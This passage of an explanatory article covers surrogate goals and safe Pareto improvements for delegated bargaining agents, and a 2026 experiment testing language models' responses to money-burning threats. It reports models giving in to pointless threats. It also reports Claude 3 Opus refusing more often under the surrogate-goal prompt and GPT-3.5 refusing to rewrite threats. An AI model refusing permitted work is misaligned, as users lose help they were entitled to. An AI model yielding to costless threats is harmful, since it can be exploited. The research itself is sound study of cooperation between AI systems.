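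The goal shouldn't affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it, either. B doesn't want an agent that spends company funds to stop strangers from burning banknotes. Baumann chose a platinum sphere partly because such spheres hardly ever occur. The goal could instead become active only when somebody makes a threat, but then the agent has to tell threats from ordinary trade.

A threatener might also threaten both to run the ads and to burn money. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as one that makes larger spheres worse. Someone who wants a more frightening threat can then name a bigger sphere rather than add murder to the threat.

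### Improvements that don't depend on who gives in

If the agent gives in with probability *q*, instead of the example's 70 per cent, switching from ads to burning money saves B 500(1 − *q*) on average and leaves A's payoff unchanged. Neither firm is worse off at any value of *q*, so they don't have to agree on what *q* is.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They consider people who let representatives play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives would have played. Proving this requires an assumption about how the representatives' behaviour before the change relates to their behaviour after it.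 One such assumption is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. This corresponds to requiring B's agent to respond to burning money as it would to ads.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2024) asked whether players who do have beliefs about each other would choose such improvements for themselves. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, the players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program can include a *renegotiation* step. If the programs' original choices would lead to a wasteful conflict, the program switches to an outcome that is better for both players, provided the other program will also switch.

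If A knew that a clash would always end in a generous settlement, it could demand more at the start. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is still willing to renegotiate up to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the running example, that payoff is 0 for each firm, because the worst efficient outcome for A is that B stays undisturbed, and the worst for B is that it leaves. A firm that ends up with 0 does no better than if it had given way completely, so the prospect of renegotiation doesn't reward it for being stubborn. But 0 is much better than the −100 and −200 that the firms get when the ads run.

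This guarantee limits how bad the outcome can be when two commitments conflict, but it doesn't determine who gets the 300. It also requires both players to have programs that can recognise each other's willingness to renegotiate.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as the models would respond to an ordinary threat.

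The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with alternative versions of the same threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to recommend whether to give in, and the researchers usually asked it 20 times to estimate how often it gave in.

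They compared four methods:

- **A prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps.** The model decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten text.
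- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step is a new conversation, so when the model decides in the last step, its prompt contains only an ordinary threat and no mention of surrogate goals. If the prompt mentioned them, the model might work out that burning ScamCo's money does the restaurant no harm, and refuse for that reason. That refusal would be sensible in isolation but would defeat the purpose of the surrogate goal.

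The researchers scored each method by the squared difference between how often the model gave in to surrogate threats and how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, so estimates of two identical probabilities will usually differ slightly, and the researchers subtracted the difference that chance alone would produce.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody makes a threat |
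|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5% if the model reasons first, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column shows results from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, which tested whether burning money had started to affect the models' responses in general. The three-step method did best because it changes the model's response only when it detects a surrogate threat. It also had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often.

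The ranking of fine-tuning against the three-step method is less reliable than it looks, because it relies largely on results from different models. The researchers could fine-tune only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to rewrite threats so often that its three-step results covered just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The simple prompt is more clearly weak, since it did worst with every model.

In preliminary runs, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen few truly pointless threats in their training text. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves unless somebody pays $100, the other character probably has a reason to mind. Other models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. Either habit would have made the experiment meaningless, because a model that treats all threats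 alike will treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones even without a surrogate goal. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones.

A bargaining agent that gives in to pointless threats is very easy to exploit. A threatener could choose a penalty that it loses nothing by imposing, and it would then expect to gain from the threat whenever there was any chance of the agent giving in.

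Although the paper appeared in 2026, its experiment used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released in November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Newer models may be better at recognising pointless threats and at following a surrogate-goal prompt, but the experiment didn't include them.

The experiment tested only whether the agent's response stayed the same. The researchers set the costs equal in the scenarios, and no threatener had to be convinced that the surrogate goal was real or decide which threat to make. The models could only give in or refuse. A real firm facing negative ads could respond with a positive campaign, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response would be when the other side threatens to burn its own money.
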